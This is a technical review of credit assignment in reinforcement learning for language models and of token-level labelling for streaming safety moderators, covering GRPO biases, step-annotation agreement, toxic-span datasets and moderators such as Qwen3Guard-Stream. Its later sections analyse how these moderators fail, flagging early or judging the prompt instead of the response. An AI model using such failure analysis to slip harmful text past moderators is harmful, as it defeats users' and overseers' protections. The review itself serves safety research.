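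Subtracting the group mean is harmless because it gives the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by the constant $(G-1)/G$, which adjusting the training step size can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation biases the estimator, because the divisor varies from question to question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias because questions that the model almost always or almost never solves get extra weight. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

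Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the division does when rewards are either 0 or 1. With large groups, training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, instead of the success rate $p$. A one-point gain on a question that the model solves 5% of the time then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%. The expected update for any single question still points towards a higher success rate, so the bias is in which questions training favours.

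That may be what a trainer wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that removing the division could hurt training if it is important to learn from problems where only one sample is right. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

Neither version learns anything from a group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. For a question solved 5% of the time, the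 remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of about 15%, which makes the group mean too high a baseline. The practical harm is smaller than this suggests, because a discarded group would have contributed no update anyway. With right-or-wrong rewards, the filter therefore again changes how much each question counts but not the expected direction of the update for that question.

### Longer responses, more noise

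Each additional token adds another random term to the gradient. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) assume that these terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance $V$, so the gradient from a response of $L$ tokens has variance of about $VL$. To check this, they generated 128 answers to one mathematics question with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the squared deviation from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to length. By this rule, a 30,000-token answer has 60 times the gradient variance of a 500-token answer, so the trainer needs about 60 times as many answers to average the noise down to the same level. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times lower in agent runs of 100 turns than in a single turn.

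The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, which limits the noise from long answers but also penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets about −0.0012 in a 500-token wrong answer and about −0.00012 in a 5,000-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias pushes the policy toward long wrong answers and causes part of the growth in response length during such training, which is often read as a sign of deeper reasoning. In the paper's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses grew less and wrong answers became substantially shorter when training did not divide by length or by the standard deviation of rewards.

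As a compromise, He and colleagues weight answers by the inverse of their length, then rescale the weights so that they always add up to the same total. On CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, DAPO with this weighting reached in 375 steps the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. However, their proof that the method is unbiased treats an answer's length as fixed in advance, although the policy influences it. Within a group, their strictest weights are also proportional to GRPO's, so the preference for long wrong answers should remain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* similarly points out that when averaging over tokens, length and gradient can depend on each other, so longer responses alone do not determine how the noise changes.

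### A step reward hidden in GRPO

GRPO's credit is less uniform than the formula suggests when answers in a group begin with the same words. Suppose four of the eight answers share their first sentence, and both correct answers are among them. The tokens of that sentence get +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice. These are updates to the same tokens after the same prefix, so they add up, and the average is +0.58. That equals

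$$\frac{0.5 - 0.25}{0.433},$$

which is what GRPO would assign if the sentence had a reward of its own, equal to the 50% success rate of the answers that continue from it.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that, in general, GRPO's loss is identical to one in which each shared stretch of text gets the mean reward of the answers that contain it. The proof assumes that the trainer averages over all tokens in the group and updates the model once per batch. In effect, GRPO estimates the value of each shared prefix from the few rollouts in the group that contain it, without generating more rollouts.

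How much this helps depends on how much text the answers share. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in 99.8% of groups of six and in every group of 36. But two answers that share only their first token count as overlapping, so these figures show that the effect is common, not that it is large. The overlap grew during training as the answers became more alike. Once an answer diverges from all the others, each of its remaining tokens gets that answer's reward, and in long solutions the decisive mistake may well come after that point. The hidden reward also compares a prefix with the average for the question, not with the prefix just before it, so a mediocre step after a strong opening can still get positive credit.

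Sullivan and Koller consider one consequence a flaw. If an opening leads to one excellent answer and two failures, the average score of those answers may fall below the group's average. GRPO then makes the opening less likely, and the effect is tripled because three answers contain it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of answers that share it. In one of two settings, the model trained this way averaged 55.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 48.4% with ordinary GRPO. The model scored 51.8% before any of this training, so nearly half of that difference comes from avoiding the decline that ordinary GRPO caused. The correction also has a theoretical drawback. In the plain policy gradient, an opening that appears three times should count three times, because its frequency in the sample reflects how often the policy writes it. Dividing by that count removes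 the guarantee that the gradient estimate is right on average.

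## What do people mark when they are asked to show the place?

When every token is given the verdict on the whole sequence, the model has to learn in training which tokens mattered. Alternatively, a human annotator can mark the first wrong step of a solution, the hateful words in a post or the false sentence in an answer. Marking takes time and money, and annotators often disagree about what to mark, partly because the instructions allow different answers.

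### The first wrong step

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Hunter Lightman's team at OpenAI released in 2023. It holds about 800,000 labels for steps in some 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH set. Annotators rated steps as positive, neutral or negative, and in the second phase they stopped at the first negative step. The team reported that supervision from step labels clearly beat supervision from final answers, and that its model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems.

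Annotators stop at the first error because they could reasonably disagree about later steps, such as step 4 of the rectangle example, which is valid but rests on a mistake. Stopping also saves work, since someone who doesn't know the answer has to read as far as the first mistake anyway to judge the whole solution, and marking that step takes almost no extra work.

One mark then fixes several labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the usual training objective. If a verifier gives step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step $j$ is

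$$P(j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{t<j} p_t.$$

If the verifier gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. Training raises this probability for the step $j$ that the annotator marked. The formula does not include steps after $j$, so the verifier is not trained to score steps that build on a mistake.

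Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind collected similar marks on grade-school problems for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and looked for the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The definition therefore combines two meanings of blame, because a step can be true and still have to be undone. The team labelled the steps before the mark correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

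Finding reliable annotators took some effort. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, and the team later dropped four of those, along with about a fifth of the data. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.915, a slight overestimate because the team had used the same solutions to decide whom to drop.

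Agreement was much worse on solutions with a correct final answer. Annotators gave the same verdict on whether the reasoning was sound 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Chance agreement works out to about 80%, since most such solutions are sound and two people who usually approve will usually agree. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer tends to come from a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer is subtler. Some of these flaws are still obvious, as in a solution that says "there are 2 days in a day" but reaches the right number of face masks. An annotator also rejected a sound solution because it contained a blank step.

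The two kinds of feedback gave closer results than in Lightman's project. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome verifier on final answers and a step verifier on the human step labels, and used each to choose among 96 solutions from the same model. The chosen answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome verifier and 14.1% with the step verifier. Among chosen solutions with a right answer, 4.4% and 3.5% contained a wrong step, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty from annotators' disagreements. The step verifier had also started from the outcome verifier's parameters, so it benefited from both kinds of label.

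The outcome verifier did well partly because it had learned something close to step checking. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Without a verifier, the kind of feedback mattered more. A model that imitated human-written solutions had flawed reasoning behind 11.4% of its correct answers, compared with 19.8% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. The two models got nearly the same share of answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%).

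PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels, on harder problems. Either difference could explain why human labels helped more there.

### When experts disagree about the step

Zheng and colleagues needed human marks for PROCESSBENCH, a test set of 3,400 solutions, rather than for training. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had passed an examination, but they still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three experts gave the same answer.

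About 30% of the solutions failed this test. Among those that passed, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the sound grade-school solutions but only 66.7% of the flawed ones. On the hardest set, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Counting the discarded solutions, the first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of all solutions. The benchmark therefore contains only solutions that experts could eventually agree on, and a verifier's score on it is weak evidence of how well the verifier judges contested ones.

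A verifier has to name the earliest wrong step or declare the solution sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions and its accuracy $b$ on sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A verifier that approves everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives a plain average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step count as flawed. They make up more than half of the solutions with right answers in the hardest set, so a verifier that checked only the answers would do badly there.

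The location of an error also depends on how the text is divided. Some models in the benchmark wrote many short fragments, and others wrote long paragraphs with several inferences in each. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model change the paragraph breaks before any expert saw the solutions.

What people mark also depends on the marking rules. Under the manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), another set of annotated grade-school solutions, an unnecessary or repeated step is not an error if it does no damage. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies a stricter rule, using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to mark the first step that lacks justification. Its verifier should therefore flag a true but unjustified step before the experts mark an error. Across three successive checkpoints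 of one training run, the number of flags before the experts' mark rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper attributes most of its shortfall on PROCESSBENCH to this difference in rules, but it did not check whether the early flags fall on unjustified steps. Some of Lean's labels are also wrong by human standards. For example, one mathematically sound step is labeled an error because its formal translation misnames a lemma in the library.

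Researchers who produce step labels by machine often have people check a sample. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), reviewers checked 450 labels and corrected 46, about 10%. They saw each machine label as they judged it, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. For *PRO-Step* (2026), the research team labelled 50 runs of a model that searches for information before it answers. They used the same criteria as the model that had labelled the runs first, and the two sets of labels agreed on 84% of steps.

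*PRO-Step* reports a further audit, by a frontier model, in which agreement varied widely with the type of step. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge has to decide whether a passage of thinking adds useful new information. An average over all steps would hide that agreement on reasoning steps is barely better than chance.

### Which words make a post toxic?

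In toxic-span datasets, annotators mark words instead of steps. A widely used one comes from Task 5 of SemEval 2021, part of an annual series of competitions in language processing. As *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes, it has 10,629 posts, and a competing system had to output the positions of the characters that make a post toxic. If $S$ is the system's set of characters and $G$ is the set from the human raters, the score for a post works out as

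$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}.$$

The marked passages are mostly short. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives an average of 2.29 words, with a maximum of 176. Some contain mouse-selection errors. *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) found that about 10% did not line up with word boundaries, because they included a stray space, consisted of one random letter, or covered "ou" without the "Y". A short script can repair those, but not the errors that *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* describes, in which raters marked harmless words or missed toxic ones.

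Some toxic posts have no marks. According to *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), these make up 6.1% of the posts in the SemEval training data and 19.7% in the test data. A sarcastic or veiled insult can be toxic as a whole without containing a toxic word, so marking nothing in it may be correct.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab for *HateXplain*. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify it. They marked about 5.5 words per post, and posts across the dataset average 23 words. The workers who highlighted a post had not always labelled it, so some highlights are one person's reasons for another person's label. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words on lists of offensive terms,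 which favours posts with an obvious word to mark. Workers would probably find it harder to agree on what to mark in ordinary text.

The table shows agreement figures from later work for both the verdict and the marks. They are given as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The first two rows come from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the third comes from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which presents a new toxicity dataset.

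| Dataset | Annotators | Agreement on the verdict | Agreement on the marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English posts) | three crowd workers per post | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese comments on politicians) | two experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| TRuST (English) | trained students | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Annotators therefore disagree about which words make a post toxic roughly as often as they disagree about whether it is toxic. The TRuST agreement figure is on the high side because its measure gives partial credit when one person's marks contain another's. TRuST's annotators marked either individual words or the whole sentence.

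Suppose three people read "Go back where you came from, idiot". The first marks "idiot", the second marks the other six words, and the third marks everything. All three consider the sentence toxic, yet the first two marked no words in common. Each word has two votes, so a majority vote marks the entire sentence, although two of the three people thought only part of it was toxic.

Muscato and colleagues argue against reducing such marks to a single correct answer. They trained classifiers either on the words that a majority had marked or on graded weights that reflect how many people marked each word. With graded weights, the overlap between the model's important words and the human ones rose from 0.651 to 0.681 on HateXplain but fell from 0.745 to 0.655 on the Portuguese comments. The training loss changed along with the labels, so the labels alone may not explain these results. The pattern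 still makes sense, because grading preserves more information when annotators disagree a lot, and the two experts who marked the Portuguese comments mostly agreed.

Training annotators can raise agreement. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which presents a multilingual hate-speech dataset, gave its annotators extra guidance sessions and had them mark the posts again, after which they agreed more. The guidance probably removed some real errors, but it may also have taught everyone the same arbitrary habit, such as always marking the slur and never the threat next to it. Either change would raise the agreement score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

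Highlights are also limited as training data for streaming moderation because they mark the reasons for a verdict, which need not begin where the text first becomes harmful. If a threat becomes clear only at its last word, an annotator may still highlight the whole sentence. A moderator trained to flag text at the start of each highlight would flag that sentence before the threat was clear. Training sets for streaming moderators rely largely on other models' labels of where the harm begins.

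### From marked errors to rewards

Human marks can also become rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers read a model's answers to factual questions, along with the source passages. The workers marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that contained false or unverifiable claims. They judged missing information for the answer as a whole, because an omission has no location in the text.

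Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant and 92% of the time on whether a sentence was false. Wu and colleagues therefore discarded the exact boundaries and labelled whole segments, using clauses (split at commas and semicolons) for relevance and sentences for facts. A segment counts as faulty if any marked passage overlaps it.

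They then trained a reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning, token $t$ gets the reward

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\,R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $k$ is the type of error, $w_k$ its weight, and $T_j^k$ the last token of segment $j$. $R_k$ is the reward model's score for that segment of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that last token and 0 elsewhere. The final term penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. For relevance and facts, a good segment scores +1 and a bad one −1, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. If a true sentence has a relevant first clause and an irrelevant second one, the policy gets +0.3 at the end of the first clause and −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2 at the end of the second. The other tokens get only the drift penalty, and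 the training algorithm, PPO, uses its value model to divide the credit within each segment.

The same workers also ranked whole answers, four to a question, and Wu and colleagues trained a second policy on those preferences. Marking the errors in one answer and ranking four answers each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. On 200 test questions, workers preferred the policy trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the other policy 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The gap, 61 questions against 49, could easily be chance. The evidence on completeness is stronger, since the policy trained on marked errors won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%, but incompleteness is the one kind of error whose location workers did not mark. Human annotators also found fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors in that policy's answers. Because it was trained with separate rewards for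 different kinds of error, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing where the errors were.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues better isolates the effect of location, though it uses no human marks. They used scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, to train GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. One policy got a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. As in potential shaping, these rewards add up to the single reward plus a constant, so only the timing changes. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. The team tuned the settings separately for each method,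 but the result suggests that a well-placed reward can speed up learning even when it adds no new judgment about the whole text.

Separate rewards also have to be weighted, and the weights trade one kind of error against another. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from about 110 to 75 tokens, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factually sound fell from 86% to 76%. The reward models also make mistakes. The relevance model was right on about 70% of clauses, and the factuality model was right on about 78% of sentences.

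Workers also rewrote each answer to remove the errors they had marked. Wu and colleagues used these corrections to identify which facts from the source passages a complete answer needs, then ranked other sampled answers by how many of those facts they included. This gave them 6,821 comparisons for training the completeness model without anyone comparing those answers by hand.

### Choosing what to label

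Labeling a solution that a verifier already judges correctly partly wastes an annotator's time. Uesato and colleagues collected labels on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Lightman and colleagues reported that active learning, in which the current model helps decide what people label next, made step labels considerably more useful.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule. Its verifier has many small output layers, called heads, on top of one shared model, and each head gives a probability that a step is correct. The verifier sends a solution for labelling if the heads' average probability for a step is between 5% and 95%, or if the standard deviation of their predictions is above 0.005. It applies this test to each step up to the first one it classifies as wrong, since later steps would get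 no label.

This verifier needed half the labels from a pool of 100,000 solutions to match the PROCESSBENCH score of a verifier trained on all of them. Spending the same labeling budget on randomly chosen solutions gave a score 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds by testing twelve combinations on the benchmark itself, which inflates the best one's score, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

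A language model, QwQ-32B, produced the labels in this experiment, so the saving is in computation. The saving might be smaller with human annotators. The rule selects solutions on which the verifier is unsure, and these may well include many on which experts disagree. A project that needs three matching opinions per solution, as PROCESSBENCH did, would then pay for more opinions on each solution and discard more solutions.

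Gadetsky and colleagues train a verifier without labels. They take the solutions in PRM800K, remove the human ratings, and use a language model's probabilities for where the first error lies. They still use the experts' marks in PROCESSBENCH to check whether the verifier points to the right step.

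## How are the tokens of a harmful response labelled?

Labelling the tokens of enough responses by hand to train a streaming moderator would be too expensive, so developers have models produce the labels. Li and colleagues have a language model label the sentences of a response, then use a grammatical rule to pick out the harmful words. The Qwen team samples many continuations of each prefix and has another language model judge the text so far. Lenin and colleagues generate a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they know where the harmful text begins.

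The table shows how these methods would label an invented response to a request for a phishing email, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The labels are for a case where nearly all continuations sampled from the second sentence on are harmful, and the judge flags the response only from the third.

| Sentence | Grammar rule | Sampling alone | Sampling plus judge | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
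| Phishing is illegal. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still, here is how people do it. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the logo of the bank into the email. | 1 for "copy", "logo", "bank" and "email", 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Please use this responsibly. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row differs because Li and colleagues label each sentence by its own content, while the sampling and construction methods label prefixes. A prefix that contains the phishing advice stays harmful whatever follows it.

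### Sentence labels and a rule of grammar

Li and colleagues started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless responses. They used a language model to split each response into sentences and label each sentence as harmful or harmless. They then filtered the responses by the maximum rule, dropping harmful responses with no harmful sentence and harmless responses with at least one. In harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and gave function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, the label 0. They also gave the label 0 to every word in harmless sentences.

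The resulting dataset, FineHarm (June 2025), has 12,837 harmful and 16,245 harmless responses. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 33% of the words are labelled harmful. The number of harmful responses had fallen by 9% and the number of harmless ones by 45%. The paper describes no removal step other than the filter, so the language model apparently marked a sentence as harmful in nearly half of the harmless responses. This may be because it was instructed to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive". If so, the filter removed many harmless discussions of sensitive topics, which are the responses that a moderator most needs to learn not to flag.

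Li and colleagues tried two other approaches before settling on the grammar rule. The first fed a harmful response to a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of the same model, then marked the tokens whose probabilities differed widely, using 0.5 as the threshold. This could mark harmless words, because the two models may differ most where the safety-trained one is likely to start a refusal instead. The second asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and treated the deleted words as harmful. Li and colleagues inspected both sets of labels and found neither acceptable. The deletion method may have deserved a trial with better instructions, since an example in them removed "regardless of" from a sentence about respecting people whatever their beliefs.

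They also trained a small monitor on each kind of label. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, was 89.9 with the probability differences, 92.8 with the deletions and 97.9 with the grammar rule. These scores measure how well the monitor classifies whole responses, not whether the labels mark the right tokens.

The full monitor has one output layer that scores each token and another that scores the whole response from its last token. Besides the usual cross-entropy for both, training adds a term that links them. If $c$ is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and $m$ is the highest token score, the term is

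$$-\log(1 - c + c\,m).$$

With $c = 0.9$, the loss term is 1.27 if the highest token score is 0.2 and 0.05 if it is 0.95. This term expresses one half of the maximum rule, that a harmful response must contain a harmful token. It is close to zero when a token scores high in a response that the model classifies as harmless, so the token labels have to prevent that error. After training, the team discards the response layer.

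In use, the monitor stops a response once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall (the share of harmful responses flagged) from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues used $k = 4$ for their main results. Macro F1 ranged from 95.6 to 97.9 across three monitor sizes, and the monitor stopped harmful responses after an average of 18% of their tokens.

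Training on partial text helped. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on finished responses scored 92.8 on finished responses but only 78.6 when it judged the text after every token, because it then flagged 37% of the harmless responses. The monitor of the same size scored 97.5.

Stopping after 18% of the tokens is good only if the harm has begun by then, and the team did not compare the stopping points with the onset of harm. The monitor sometimes seems to react before the harm begins. Conjunctions were common among the words it responded to before it stopped a response, although the grammar rule never labels a conjunction harmful. In one example, a response calls poaching illegal, continues with "However", and then gives instructions. The monitor had learned to react to such turns because they often precede harm.

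Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, compared where moderators stopped a response with where the harm began. People marked the harmful tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the harmful passages were easy to locate. Both the 7-billion-parameter monitor and the Qwen team's streaming moderator tended to stop the response before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues, who propose a rival method that uses no token labels, attribute this to overfitting to keywords, but a moderator that anticipated harm or judged the prompt would also stop early. They also tested the monitor on three outside benchmarks, where its F1 for harmful responses averaged 74.5, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Other datasets define unsafe content differently, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

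The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes substantial noise in the FineHarm labels, based on manual inspection, but gives no error rate. It also objects to labelling single tokens. The phishing example illustrates this objection, since "logo" and "bank" become harmful only as part of the instruction.

*SentGuard* (2026) likewise argues that token-level moderators make unstable decisions and raise false alarms, especially on long reasoning where evidence of harm builds gradually. Its moderator checks each completed sentence and shows the user only text that has passed. This avoids deciding which word of a sentence is harmful, but the user has to wait for each sentence to be finished and checked.

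### Sampling continuations and asking a judge

Qwen3Guard-Stream (October 2025) is the streaming version of the Qwen team's moderator. To label its training data, the team started from responses already labelled unsafe or "controversial", a category for content on which safety policies differ. As the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes, several language models wrote $k$ continuations of every prefix, and the team's full-response guard classified each completed text. The share of bad outcomes after token $t$ is

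$$s_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the guard classifies completion } j \text{ as unsafe or controversial}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sampling flags the prefix if $s_t$ is at least 0.85, a threshold that agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

If a prefix already contains harmful instructions, every continuation contains them too, so an accurate guard should classify nearly all of the completed texts as unsafe. But $s_t$ can also be high before anything harmful appears. After a prompt that asks for a phishing email and an opening such as "Still, here is how", most models might go on to write the email. The word "how" would get a high score even though it is harmless. Kavumba and colleagues, who want a moderator that forecasts harm, would keep that score. The Qwen team wants to find where harm has begun, so it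 has to remove such cases.

A large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges whether each flagged prefix is unsafe as it stands. The model is instructed not to predict what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both sampling and the model flag the prefix as unsafe. That token and all later ones take the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens are labelled safe.

Adding the judge can therefore move the onset later than sampling alone would, but never earlier. Since $s_t$ should stay high once harm has appeared, the exact position of the onset probably depends mostly on the judge. Sampling still limits how many prefixes the judge has to evaluate, and it can prevent the onset from being placed at a prefix that the judge flags but that usually leads to a harmless ending.

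The Qwen3Guard-Stream team adapted its method from Zhang and colleagues, who had combined sampling with a judge to label reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if sampling and the judge placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of their data. The Qwen3Guard-Stream team instead keeps searching the response for a token on which the two agree.

In calculations, sampling typically errs by missing a wrong step, because the model can recover from it. In moderation, the main risk is that sampling flags text too early, because a later sentence can't remove harmful instructions that the user has already read.

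The *SingProbe Technical Report* notes that producing the labels takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per prefix, a 500-token response would need 4,000 continuations and 4,000 guard verdicts before the judge runs.

Streaming also lowers accuracy somewhat. The table gives average F1 on response benchmarks for the full-response guard, followed by the streaming moderator. On each benchmark, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* counts controversial responses as safe or as unsafe, whichever gives the better score.

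| Benchmarks | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
| Chinese | 84.9 → 81.9 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 87.1 → 85.0 |
| Multilingual | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The Qwen team reports an average loss of about two points and attributes it to the moderator having to decide from partial text. On responses, the loss ranges from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Errors in the derived labels may also contribute, but comparing two different kinds of model can't separate these causes.

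The moderator flags a response only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial, so a single stray token doesn't trigger a flag. The team tested it against human annotations, excluding responses on which the annotators disagreed, and found that its first flag fell within the earliest unsafe sentence about 86% of the time.

This seems to conflict with the early flags that Fang and colleagues observed. The unit of measurement may explain part of the difference, because a flag on the first word of a harmful sentence counts as a hit by the Qwen team's standard but as early by a standard that labels individual tokens. It can't explain flags near the start of a response whose harm comes much later. Such responses are rare in ordinary safety data, so the Qwen team's test may contain few of them. On SingStreamBench, which includes many responses with safe openings, the 8-billion-parameter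 moderator ranks a random harmful token above a random harmless one 87% of the time, compared with 95% on FineHarm.

### Building a response around a known onset

Lenin and colleagues at Astroware AI developed their method after a conventional one failed. For the first training corpus of HaloGuard 2.0 (2026), a judge quoted the earliest passage that made each unsafe response unsafe, and a program located the quotation in the text. Tokens before that point got the label 0, and the rest got 1. The team excluded responses on which two judges disagreed. The team itself reported the figures that follow.

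Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in that corpus open with safe text, so labelling from the onset of harm gives nearly all of them the same token labels as copying the response's label to every token. Having judges locate the harm therefore added almost nothing to what the moderator could learn. The moderator could lower its loss by estimating from the prompt, before reading much of the response, whether the response would be harmful.

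To measure this tendency to judge the prompt instead of the response, Lenin and colleagues wrote 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A moderator that judges only the prompt must treat both answers alike. The first moderator, which they call the base guard, flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful answers, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the point where the answer turned harmful.

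The base guard never flagged only the safe answer in a pair, which the team takes as further evidence that it was judging the prompt. That inference is doubtful, because a moderator that ignored the answers could not have separated any pair. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, so it did use the answers to some extent. The stronger evidence for the team's view is that it treated both answers alike in 86% of pairs.

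False alarms on the benchmarks support the same conclusion. In an intermediate version of the moderator, 37% of them came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, the safe responses it wrongly flagged already had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.24 for the safe responses it did not flag. Only one token of the response was available at that point, so most of the difference must come from the prompt. Such a moderator would interrupt refusals and safety advice because of the prompt.

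When the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses on sensitive topics as safe without adding matching unsafe ones, the false-alarm rate halved but recall fell by 17 points. The moderator had apparently begun to treat whole topics as safe.

The team therefore built a corrective corpus of 106,043 responses, half of them unsafe. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length. In 51.2% of the unsafe responses, a model wrote a safe opening, such as a caveat, a refusal or an overview, and then separately wrote the harmful continuation. A program can record where the continuation begins, so nobody has to search for the onset of harm. An independent judge checked the safety labels of both responses in each pair.

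Lenin and colleagues call these onsets exact. The position of the join is exact, but a harmful continuation might begin with a few harmless words, so the first harmful word could come slightly later. The style may also change at the join, and a moderator could learn to detect that change instead of the harm.

The team had already run into a related problem with an early version of the corpus, in which different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Training on that version raised accuracy on the matched pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The team suspects that the moderator had partly learned to recognise the models' writing styles. In the final corpus, the same model writes both twins.

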